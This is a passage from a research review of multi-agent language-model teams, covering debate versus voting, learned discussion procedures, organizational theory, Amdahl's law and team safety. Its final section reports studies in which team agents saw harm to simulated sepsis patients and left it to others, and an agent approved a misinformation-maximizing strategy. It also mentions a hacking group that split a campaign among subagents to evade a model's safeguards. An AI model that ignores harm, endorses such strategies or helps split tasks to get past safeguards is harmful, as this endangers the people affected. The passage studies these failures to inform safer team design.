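*K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds (including the first, in which the agents answer alone), and *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer. If five agents answer and then revise once, and prompts and answers are equally long, *k* = 10 + 20 × ½ = 20, so the debate uses as many tokens as twenty independent answers. Comparing it with a single answer is therefore unfair, though many studies have done so.

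*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with both alternatives on 23 small models. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

| Percentage correct | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school word problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
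| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the four tasks, but it never did significantly better than the vote, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens. In a separate test with mixed teams, nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. Teams of three different models scored about one point lower than votes over answers from the same models.

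Ferreira and colleagues noticed that long debates sometimes overflowed the context window without warning. Before they fixed this, debate appeared to score an average of 1.8 points below voting, so earlier experiments may also have slightly understated how well debate performs.

Other studies had similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine, covering debate and other kinds of team, and found that teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents that could answer repeatedly or had a matched budget. *Debate or Vote* (2025) is a particularly clear case because the vote used the debaters' own first answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, the debate 71.5 percent, and a vote on the first answers 74.7 percent. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also reports that repeated sampling consistently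 beat agent-based methods under fixed budgets.

A simple model explains how discussion can do harm. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents are right, the expected change in that share is

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

which is negative whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, the threshold is 75 percent. One round would raise a team from 60 percent to 66 percent, but lower a team from 90 percent to 84 percent. The model assumes that agents change their minds at the same rate however many of the others agree with them, which is unlikely. In another of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's forecasts, criticism from the other agents suppressed a minority view that was correct.

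Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all the agents have the same information, their messages can't add information about the answer. Debate may still help, because it gives the models more chances to reason, but independent answers do that too and use less compute. The proof doesn't apply to the six agents reviewing bridges, because each has read different inspection reports.

Even then, the agents have to mention the right facts and use them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with one open model on a task that splits the evidence between agents. Debate did better than a vote that had a smaller budget, but worse than guessing randomly among the four possible answers.

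Some results are more favorable to debate. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debating teams generally beat single agents, though models that were good at solving problems alone were not always good at debating them. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting slightly on average, with many wins and losses canceling out. Using debate only on the questions where it helps could therefore improve results further, but nobody seems to have found a reliable way to identify those questions in advance.

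The rule for ending the discussion also affects how well agents perform. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that requiring consensus improved results on knowledge tasks by 2.8 percent, while voting improved results on reasoning tasks by 13.2 percent.

### Can a team learn how to discuss?

Debate gives every agent the same instructions in every round. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) instead let a team learn from experience how to organize its discussions. Their mathematics and physics team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They chose older models because newer ones solve nearly every problem in some of the benchmarks.

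The team began with an ordinary debate and learned from 15 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. For each problem, o3-mini read the records of earlier attempts and proposed changes to the agents' roles, the phases of the discussion or how the team reached an answer. The team tried up to three new strategies in each of six rounds. If a strategy solved the problem, the team tested it on five others. A separate copy of o3-mini rejected any strategy that contained facts or solutions from a particular problem. The researchers kept ten strategies that together solved as many of the training problems as possible.

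After that, the strategies did not change. For each new problem, the team runs all ten and produces ten candidate solutions. o3-mini then reads the written reasoning, looks for specific errors without solving the problem itself, and picks the best-supported answer.

A second team of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 learned separately, from 25 graduate-level science questions. The table gives averages over five benchmarks for the mathematics and physics team and over three for the second team.

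| Percentage correct | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member, one answer | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Ordinary debate | 52.7 | 70.2 |
| Vote over ten answers from one model | 55.4 | 67.5 |
| Three copies of one model, learned strategies | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| One model performing every role, similar compute | 58.7 | 72.1 |
| Self-organizing team | 66.7 | 72.8 |

In mathematics and physics, the team beat its strongest member by 17.9 points. It led by 8 points in a fairer comparison, against o3-mini working through all the roles and phases alone with about as much compute. On knowledge and logic, the team beat a single model by only 0.7 points.

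Using different models in the team seems to matter a good deal. Three copies of o3-mini using the learned strategies scored slightly lower than one o3-mini playing all the parts. A benefit from mixing models would seem to conflict with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that mixed teams did no better than a vote, but their teams used ordinary debate and smaller models.

Different models can help one another, as in one competition problem where all three agents first gave wrong answers. o3-mini then found the right method but counted five prime numbers instead of six. DeepSeek corrected the count, Claude checked the result, and the team reached the right answer, 3,840.

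Pappu and colleagues argue that such solutions are common enough to distinguish the team from a vote. At least one member solved a mathematics or physics problem alone 59.0 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among the members' answers couldn't have reached 66.7 percent. But that judge would get only one answer from each member, while the real judge gets ten candidates from the team. More independent attempts would also have solved more problems, so the comparison exaggerates what conversation added.

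Choosing the right answer was often harder than producing it. On knowledge and logic, at least one of the team's candidates was correct 87.9 percent of the time, but the judge picked a correct one only 72.8 percent of the time. The researchers therefore asked whether teams gain more when correct reasoning is easier to recognize, a property psychologists call demonstrability. They showed ten other models pairs of one right and one wrong solution from the team and recorded how often the models chose the right one.

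They then ranked the eight benchmarks by this score and by the team's gain over its strongest member. The correlation between the rankings is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 48/504 ≈ 0.90

where *n* is the number of benchmarks and *d* is the difference between a benchmark's two ranks. No benchmark's ranks differ by more than two places, and the correlation stays high if any one benchmark is left out.

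This evidence is thin. The judges chose the right solution between 42 and 69 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent, and they scored below 56 percent on seven of the eight benchmarks. The ranking therefore depends on small differences between scores close to chance. The top three benchmarks also come from different years of the same competition, so something else about those problems may explain the gains. The idea is still plausible, since an agent that finds a mistake can help only if the others can tell that the agent is right.

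### Conversation or procedure?

Mintzberg distinguishes mutual adjustment from standardization by who decides how to coordinate the work, and when. In one of the learned strategies, the agents first name the weakest link in their shared reasoning. DeepSeek then looks for a missing case or an error, and the others may reply only with mathematical evidence. Finally, the agents decide whether the answer still holds. o3-mini wrote these steps before the team saw the problem, much as a work study analyst would. The agents can't change the steps during the discussion or choose which strategy to use.

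That makes each strategy a standardized work process, but each still leaves a lot open, including which methods to try, where the mistakes are and who corrects them. In another strategy, the agents propose methods for the problem at hand and then divide them among themselves. A trial is similar in that rules determine who speaks when, but a lawyer's next question depends on what the witness has just said. The result seems best described as a standard procedure for holding a discussion, with mutual adjustment inside each phase. The term "self-organizing" describes how the team learned better than it describes how the team works afterwards.

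Mintzberg expected procedures to suit familiar work and mutual adjustment to suit new work. The team used a procedure on problems it had never seen, probably because much of the procedure covers checking arguments, which is similar across problems even when the solutions differ. A designer of agent teams may be able to standardize the checking long before the work itself.

A model could also learn the habits of good discussion through training instead of instructions, which in Mintzberg's terms is standardizing skills. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained a small model on debates, and the model then did better in debates than a version given additional conventional training.

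Nobody has yet measured how much the learned procedures add to free conversation. The mathematics team's original debate averaged 54.1 percent, far below the 66.7 percent for the learned strategies. But the debate ran only once per problem, while the learned strategies produced ten candidates for a judge to choose from. A fairer comparison would run the original debate ten times per problem, with the same three models and the same judge.

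## Does the best team structure depend on the task?

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task, mainly because only some tasks divide into parts that agents can do separately. Which kind of team does best seems to depend less on the task. Researchers can predict the best structure fairly well for tasks they have already studied, but they haven't yet shown that they can do so for a new kind of task.

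Mintzberg expected contingency factors, such as size or a changing environment, to affect which structure works. For agents, this becomes a prediction with two parts. Suppose *P*(*s*, *t*) is the average performance of structure *s* on task *t*. There should be structures A and B, and tasks 1 and 2, for which

*P*(A, 1) > *P*(B, 1) but *P*(A, 2) < *P*(B, 2)

and a designer who knows the features of each task should be able to foresee which structure will win. If A beat B by 20 points on one task and by 2 on another, the designer could always choose A. If the ranking changed in ways nobody could foresee, the designer would have to try every structure on every job, and a theory would be no help.

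The experiments on supervision can't show whether the best structure depends on the task, because they used different models and different definitions of "flat" as well as different tasks. A better test is to compare several structures across different tasks, using the same models, tools and budget.

### Five structures on six tasks

Kim and colleagues compared five structures on six benchmarks: a single agent; centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams; and independent agents whose results a final step simply joins together. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, so they tested 5 × (4 × 9 + 2 × 8) = 260 combinations of structure, model and benchmark.

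Every structure used an average of about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task. A single agent spread them over about 7 turns, or roughly 670 tokens per turn, while a centralized team spread them over about 28, or roughly 170 per turn. Matching the totals shows how best to use a given number of tokens, but it puts teams at a disadvantage because designers usually allow them more.

| Percentage of tasks solved | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
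|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

The remaining benchmark consists of jobs done by typing commands into a computer terminal. A single agent completed 34 percent of them, independent agents 35 percent and a centralized team 28 percent. Among the teams, the hybrid did best at software repair and crafting, but a single agent beat it at both.

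Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why teams did so well at finance and so badly at crafting. To make a wall from the stone diorite, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite into place and crafts the wall. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, but looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these things in turn and made little progress on any of them.

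Whether a team or a single agent does better depends on the task. The best team beat the single agent by 28 points at financial analysis, but the single agent beat the best team by 22 at crafting. Whether the team is centralized or decentralized matters much less, with scores never more than 5 points apart on the five tasks in the table. Which of the two scores higher does vary by task, but the centralized team leads by only 1 or 2 points when it leads, and its lead at software repair is based on just 20 problems for each model.

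The results are hard to use as a test of Mintzberg's theory because the strongest one is about whether to divide the work at all, while the theory is about how to coordinate work that people have already divided.

Kim and colleagues also report that the ranking of structures was stable across tasks, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. This statistic compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

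*C* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number in opposite orders. Five structures make ten pairs. Seven of these switch order between financial analysis and crafting, so for those two tasks τ = (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4. A figure of 0.89 is hard to reconcile with these success rates. It may describe something else, such as coordination overhead, which depended mainly on the structure.

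The study's figures for error amplification, 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralized teams, estimate how coordination failures multiply the work in the agents' records. But the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

### How well can researchers predict the best structure?

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the 260 results. It predicts a success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, how often a single agent succeeds, and several measures of coordination. For combinations left out of the fitting, it accounted for 37.3 percent of the variation in success rates. A simpler formula using only capability and the numbers of tools and agents accounted for 36.0 percent, so the details of coordination hardly improved the prediction.

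The formula did better at choosing a structure. It picked the best of the five in 87 percent of the cases left out, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a formula based only on the model's capability. But those cases came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the formula. A tougher comparison would be the rule of using whatever structure worked best for other models on that task. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the formula predicted its success rates poorly.

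Their best-known finding is a threshold. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is a single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent. Above that, extra agents should do more harm than good, presumably because they leave few failures to correct but still use up the budget. The rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and terminal work.

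The exact threshold is uncertain, because the 0.040 could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.074 and 0.155. On average, decentralized teams also did slightly better than a single agent at office work, even though the single agent already solved 63 percent of the tasks. A more serious problem is that the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, so they are not independent tests. When the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer be confident in the term that expresses the threshold. The link between a single agent's success and success in general remained, but it may only mean that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure, not as a universal principle.

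The formula also has no measure of whether a task divides into independent parts, which seems to be the main reason for the results. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and financial analysis (0.41) and crafting (0.42) scored nearly the same. They concluded that divisibility is what matters. This is believable, but they based it on examining the records after the fact. A designer with a new task would have to judge its divisibility without help from the formula.

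The best structure may also depend on the model. Centralized teams from all three companies did better at web research with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents than with the reverse. Cursor saved money on coding by using a strong orchestrator and weak subagents.

### Do newer models still need teams?

Vals AI tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building 50 web applications from written specifications (*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?*, 2026). Each model worked both alone and as the leader of a team with up to five subagents at once, at two levels of reasoning effort. The score is the average share of an application's tests that passed.

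| Model and effort | Score alone | Score with a team | Cost alone | Cost with a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6 | 84.9 | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0 | 90.4 | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5 | 91.2 | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8 | 93.2 | $23.77 | $122 |

Only the 7.3-point gain for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. This fits the idea that teams help less when a single agent already does well, but the gain started from a score of 77.6, far above the threshold of 45. A score based on tests passed isn't the same as a rate of tasks solved, and the team spent two and a half times as much as the single agent. The threshold therefore probably depends on the measure and the budget, so a designer can't assume it applies to other cases. A single GPT 6 Sol agent at maximum effort also scored higher than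 the medium-effort team, though it cost more and took three times as long.

Vals AI gave GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 the same short instruction to divide the work, delegate it and check the result, but the two models organized their teams differently. GPT 6 Sol split the application among parallel subagents within minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 usually first wrote a shared contract for how the parts should fit together, then used builders and testers in successive waves. In Mintzberg's terms, Claude Opus 5.5 added output standards to direct supervision. At maximum effort, using a team reduced GPT 6 Sol's typical time from 38 minutes to 28, but raised Claude Opus 5.5's from 75 to 174. A designer who asks for a team without specifying its structure may get different structures from different models.

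If the best structure depends on the task, a system that designs a new workflow for each task should beat a fixed one. *Do More Agents Help?* (Tao Lin, 2026) offers some support for this. With GPT-4.1, five of six team designs scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower than a single agent on average over ten benchmarks, and the sixth scored about the same as the single agent. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, a workflow generated while the system was running scored 66.7 percent, more than 20 points above the best rival that did not use Claude. The GAIA result is hard to interpret because a better model could explain much of the gap.

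### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have long studied how much faster a job gets when several machines share it. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part that can't be shared sets a limit. If a fraction *p* of the job can run in parallel, then *n* machines can do the whole job at most

*S*(*n*) = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as one. The 1 − *p* takes as long as before, and only the rest gets shorter.

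In the example of the twelve bridges, a single agent makes thirteen calls. A team can divide the twelve reviews among its agents but can't divide the final report, so *p* is 12/13. With six agents, the speedup is at most 13/3, or about 4.3, which matches the drop in the longest chain of calls from thirteen to three. With twelve agents, the limit is 6.5, and a thirteenth agent doesn't help unless two agents can split a review.

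Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether the same limit applies to agents. Each job consisted of twenty programming subtasks, for a mathematics library, a data analysis or a drawing. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they set the dependencies between subtasks themselves. In the most parallel version, eighteen subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten had to be done in sequence, and in the most serial version, sixteen depended on one another. Teams had one to five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

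| Version | Parallel share | Limit with five agents | Limit with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most parallel | 0.9 | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Most serial | 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the speedups ranked in the order Amdahl's law predicts. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the law's limit even on the most parallel jobs. On the most serial jobs, teams were on average only 1.13 times as fast as a single agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens.

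This is the clearest evidence that a designer can foresee when a team will help, because the researchers derived the order from the structure of the tasks before running them. But it concerns speed, and Amdahl's law doesn't predict the quality of the work. The tasks also came with a list of their dependencies, which a team writing a program from a vague request would first have to discover.

### Planned teams and teams that organize themselves

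In a second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and told each other what they were doing. The typical team was now slower than a single agent.

| Median | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents choose subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The agents that organized themselves sometimes edited the same file at the same time, and one silently erased the other's work. They also rewrote files that teammates had finished and started subtasks before their prerequisites were ready. They sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without getting anything done. As these teams grew, they used more tokens but did not get faster.

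In planned teams, nobody else could take over a slow agent's work, so everyone who needed the result had to wait. Delays were longer when subtasks formed a chain. Agents that chose their own work could pick up what a slow teammate had not started. This saved about a second per round, which was not enough to make up for the other disadvantages of letting agents choose.

Mieczkowski and colleagues call the planned teams centralized, but no agent in them acted as an orchestrator. The researchers knew all the dependencies and divided the work themselves, so the agents spent no time or tokens on planning. In Mintzberg's terms, this is more like an analyst's work than a supervisor's, because the coordination was fixed in advance. An orchestrator would have to spend time and tokens on the plan, and might make a bad one. The experiment is therefore good evidence for planning a job whose dependencies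 are known, but it doesn't show that a supervising agent would do as well.

It also gives little support to the idea that different jobs need different kinds of team. Planned teams were faster overall with each of the three models, and their advantage was greatest on highly parallel jobs. Again, the task mostly affected whether to use a team at all.

### A rival source of design rules

In a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that designers of agent teams should borrow from distributed computing, the study of many computers working together. They say most designs for agent teams come from trial and error or from loose analogies with human organizations. Like computers in a network, agents each have only part of the information, work at the same time, exchange messages and make mistakes. Engineers already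 have remedies for the resulting problems, such as controlling who can change a shared file, or giving a slow task to two machines and using whichever result arrives first.

Mintzberg's theory and distributed computing both predict that a group in which everyone talks to everyone will have trouble as it grows, because the number of pairs rises so quickly. But Mintzberg could only advise people to divide work sensibly, while Amdahl's law can be used to calculate the maximum speedup from running work in parallel. Distributed computing therefore seems the better guide for deciding how many agents to use and which subtasks to run at the same time.

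Amdahl's law is less helpful when the parts of a job keep affecting one another. Thompson's pooled coupling resembles the parallel jobs and his sequential coupling resembles the chains, but neither experiment included reciprocal coupling, in which work goes back and forth. If a designer and an engineer must each keep adapting to the other's changes, no fixed share of the job is parallel. Mieczkowski and colleagues also acknowledge that agents communicate in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and that an agent is more likely to give a wrong answer than to crash. Network engineers have fewer rules for judging answers, such as whether a bridge deserves an urgency rating of 4. Mintzberg's standardized skills and outputs address that kind of problem, and a team's designer can combine them with a schedule based on Amdahl's law.

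### Management science for agents

Other researchers think human organizations are still a good source of ideas. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose a field called Agent Management Science, the study of how to organize and oversee agents to achieve specific goals. They draw on research about people with limited information and attention, the effort communication takes, and how organizations learn from experience, sometimes learning the wrong lessons. They treat this research as a source of hypotheses and don't expect every finding to apply to agents.

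Their first example is a system for solving research-level mathematics problems. Agents that work together tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which the researchers call an idea basin. Their system first explores alternatives, and a team then checks each promising answer. All the systems ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and tried the same 23 problems, the hardest in a set called ArXivMath.

| Structure | Problems solved |
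|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% |
| A team of four | 57% |
| Phased organization | 78% |

These percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. The difference between 8 and 18 is hard to attribute to chance, but the difference between 13 and 18 is less certain. Even if the phased organization solved every problem the team did and five more, chance would produce a split that lopsided about one time in sixteen. Extra compute could also produce such a gain, as it did when single models answered the same question many times.

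The result is impressive for mathematics and agrees with the experiment by Pappu and colleagues, in which learned procedures for discussion beat ordinary debate. But all the problems are of one type, so the result isn't evidence that the best structure depends on the task. It also doesn't show whether the same phases would help with financial analysis or hinder crafting a wall.

Lattimer and colleagues tested contingency more directly in ProgramLab, where the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task and gained up to 13 points. This satisfies the first part of the prediction, since the ranking changed while the agents stayed the same. The comparison is also close to Mintzberg's subject, because unit grouping and unit size are two of his design parameters.

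The 13 points are a maximum, but they are more than twice the largest gap between Kim and colleagues' centralized and decentralized teams. Grouping may matter more with ten agents than with the three or four in most of Kim's teams. A group of ten contains 45 pairs of agents, while two teams of five contain 20 in total. If Mintzberg's reasoning applies, separate teams should do better on jobs whose parts have little to do with one another, and one group should do better on jobs that require agents to send work back and forth. A designer could apply this rule before starting a job, as the second part of the prediction requires.

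### Which of Mintzberg's factors have researchers tested?

The factor with the most evidence is **interdependence**, or how much the parts of the work depend on each other. It isn't one of Mintzberg's four groups of contingency factors, but he used it to explain the size of units. Both Kim's and Mieczkowski's results suggest that agents, like bank branches, work best independently when their tasks are separate. The results for sequential tasks go further than Mintzberg did. A relay race needs several runners because each gets tired, but a single agent can often do every step of a task itself.

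Researchers have only loosely tested Mintzberg's prediction that work of high **complexity** requires decentralization. He used complexity to mean how much expertise someone needs to understand the work, while Kim and colleagues' complexity score combines how hard a task is with how far each step depends on earlier ones. Decentralized teams did best at both web research, which had the highest score, and office work, which had the lowest. These results don't support his prediction, but a fairer test would compare jobs that need one kind of expertise with jobs that need several.

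**Size** has received more attention, though only for small teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Kim and colleagues found that teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralized teams did best with fewer than seven, and centralized teams gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient team size for building web applications at about eight, where each agent uses the fewest tokens. That size does not produce the best or cheapest application, and total token use kept rising as teams grew.

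These numbers look much like the limits on human groups that coordinate by talking, and Mieczkowski's self-organizing teams had the trouble Mintzberg would expect. These results don't test his main claim about size, that organizations with hundreds or thousands of members need more rules and more levels. Size can also change what a group decides. The research group NERDS reports a study by Flint and colleagues in which groups built from the same model and doing the same task reached opposite outcomes only because they differed in size.

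The number of tools is the closest anyone has come to measuring the **technical system**. Kim and colleagues found that inefficient coordination did more harm when agents had many tools, but this finding also became uncertain once they accounted for having only six benchmarks.

None of these experiments varied stability, one of the two dimensions in Mintzberg's table of environments. Kim and colleagues call web research dynamic because each page affects what an agent should do next, but Mintzberg used the word for environments that people can't predict. Researchers could test this with the bridges by closing one, or changing the rating scale, while the agents are working. If Mintzberg was right, a fixed workflow should do better than open discussion when nothing changes, and its advantage should shrink as changes become more frequent. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the difference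 between a Machine Bureaucracy and an Adhocracy matters for agents.

**Age** is also missing, because the researchers assembled a new team for each job. A team that kept its notes from one bridge inspection to the next might develop its own rules, as older organizations do in Mintzberg's theory. Researchers could compare such a team in its first and tenth years.

No one tested **external power** either, which Mintzberg expected to make organizations more centralized and formal. For example, a city might require one agent to take responsibility for every rating in the report. Researchers could impose that requirement on only some teams and see whether it changes which structure produces the better report.

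## Does team structure affect how safely agents act?

A team of agents can act less safely than one agent running on the same model, even though every member has the same safety training and nobody orders harm. The size of the difference varies widely with the model and the task. Putting one agent in charge of the safety of the whole result, and writing down what that requires, has worked better than adding discussion or review.

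One likely cause is diffusion of responsibility: when several people could act on a problem, each of them is less likely to. Psychologists know it mainly from studies of bystanders. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) notes that much of the data fits a simple model in which each person's chance of helping is proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people present. If a lone witness helps with probability *c* and witnesses decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is

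1 − (1 − *c*/*N*)ᴺ

With *c* = 0.8, someone helps 80 percent of the time when there is one witness, but only about 57 percent when there are eight. The evidence for this model is thin, because most studies tested only two or three group sizes, and fear of embarrassment explains the data about as well. Some bystanders also report that they hadn't expected anyone else to step in.

Agents in a team have another reason to leave a problem alone when it is outside their assigned task.

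### Two jobs with conflicting goals

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on two programming jobs and ten consulting jobs. Each programming job had a safety goal and a business goal, and no program could meet both, so the agents had to choose between them.

In the first job, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 synthetic patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient. If a program treats *t* of the 100 patients, the average cost in dollars is

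500 + 35*t*

The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that a program catches. A program that keeps to the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it can catch at most half of the 28 cases. Catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 per patient.

In the second job, the program had to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. Half of the 90 were misinformation, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The safety goal was a list with at most 5 percent misinformation, and the business goal was 5 million views. A full list of 50 could not meet either goal. The 50 most popular articles had a total of about 4.3 million views. Only 45 articles were free of misinformation, so at least five of the 50, or 10 percent, had to be misinformation. The safety score is 1 minus the share of misinformation in the list.

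Each team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight modules, and each coder wrote one. The coders could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

| Model | Team's shortfall on sepsis (points) | Team's shortfall on news (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
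| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. So a designer can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

A higher score isn't always better. A program that treats everybody scores 100 percent on sepsis but costs $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore aim to match the balance a single agent strikes, which assumes that this balance is about right.

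### Who checks the whole program?

To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the record of every run for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm and said that another agent should deal with it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or carried on without comment. Designers usually want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, but here that left no agent responsible for safety.

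Single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on sepsis, pooled across the five models. Once the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so these behaviors account for

(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

of the gap. On the news job they account for only 16 percent, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of one result and a poor one of the other.

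The 84 percent figure doesn't prove that more checking would close the gap, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but did not control the agents' behavior. They also told the labeling model how each run had ended, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of similar jobs, found the same pattern in its records. Consulting agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow tasks ignored their emails and then stopped writing to the agents that had objected. In one run of the news job, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and another agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself. People can also exploit narrow tasks deliberately.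 Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that split a campaign among subagents to get past a model's safeguards.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond Claude. Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap with GPT models, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a bystander effect in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though its experiment involved no actual messages between agents.

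### Chat, review, a safety lead and a document

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the team. The table gives the gain in safety score, in points, over the ordinary team, pooled across the five models. The matches with Mintzberg's mechanisms are an interpretation, because the researchers cite work on bystanders and the *Challenger* disaster but not Mintzberg.

| Change | Closest mechanism | Sepsis | News |
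|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | Mutual adjustment | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | Direct supervision | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | Standardized outputs or norms | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | Both of these | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | None needed | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains from group chat on sepsis and from a safety lead on news were not statistically significant. The effect of group chat depended heavily on the model. On sepsis, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.

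**Review** did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried review by separate reviewers, by fellow coders, and by the project manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. On sepsis, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also wasn't enough, as one might expect if responsibility diffuses. Having coders report their concerns to the project manager wasn't enough either, perhaps because a coder that never runs the whole program has no concerns to report.

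The **safety lead** was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. This gave it real power, unlike the accountability label in IMACS, which often had no effect on what the software did. The role only roughly fits Mintzberg's idea of direct supervision, since the lead could repair another coder's module itself without giving an order. On the sepsis task, about three quarters of the lead's benefit was associated with more testing and with noticing and fixing more problems.

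The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work, and every coder received it. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. It seems to have made each coder more cautious within its own module, so it worked more like a shared norm than an output standard that somebody checks. That may be why the document and the lead worked best together. On the news job, the two together recovered only about two thirds of the gap. On sepsis, teams with both did better than the ordinary single agent, but some of that improvement may reflect extra treatment rather than better judgment.

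### Does it matter whether the team is flat?

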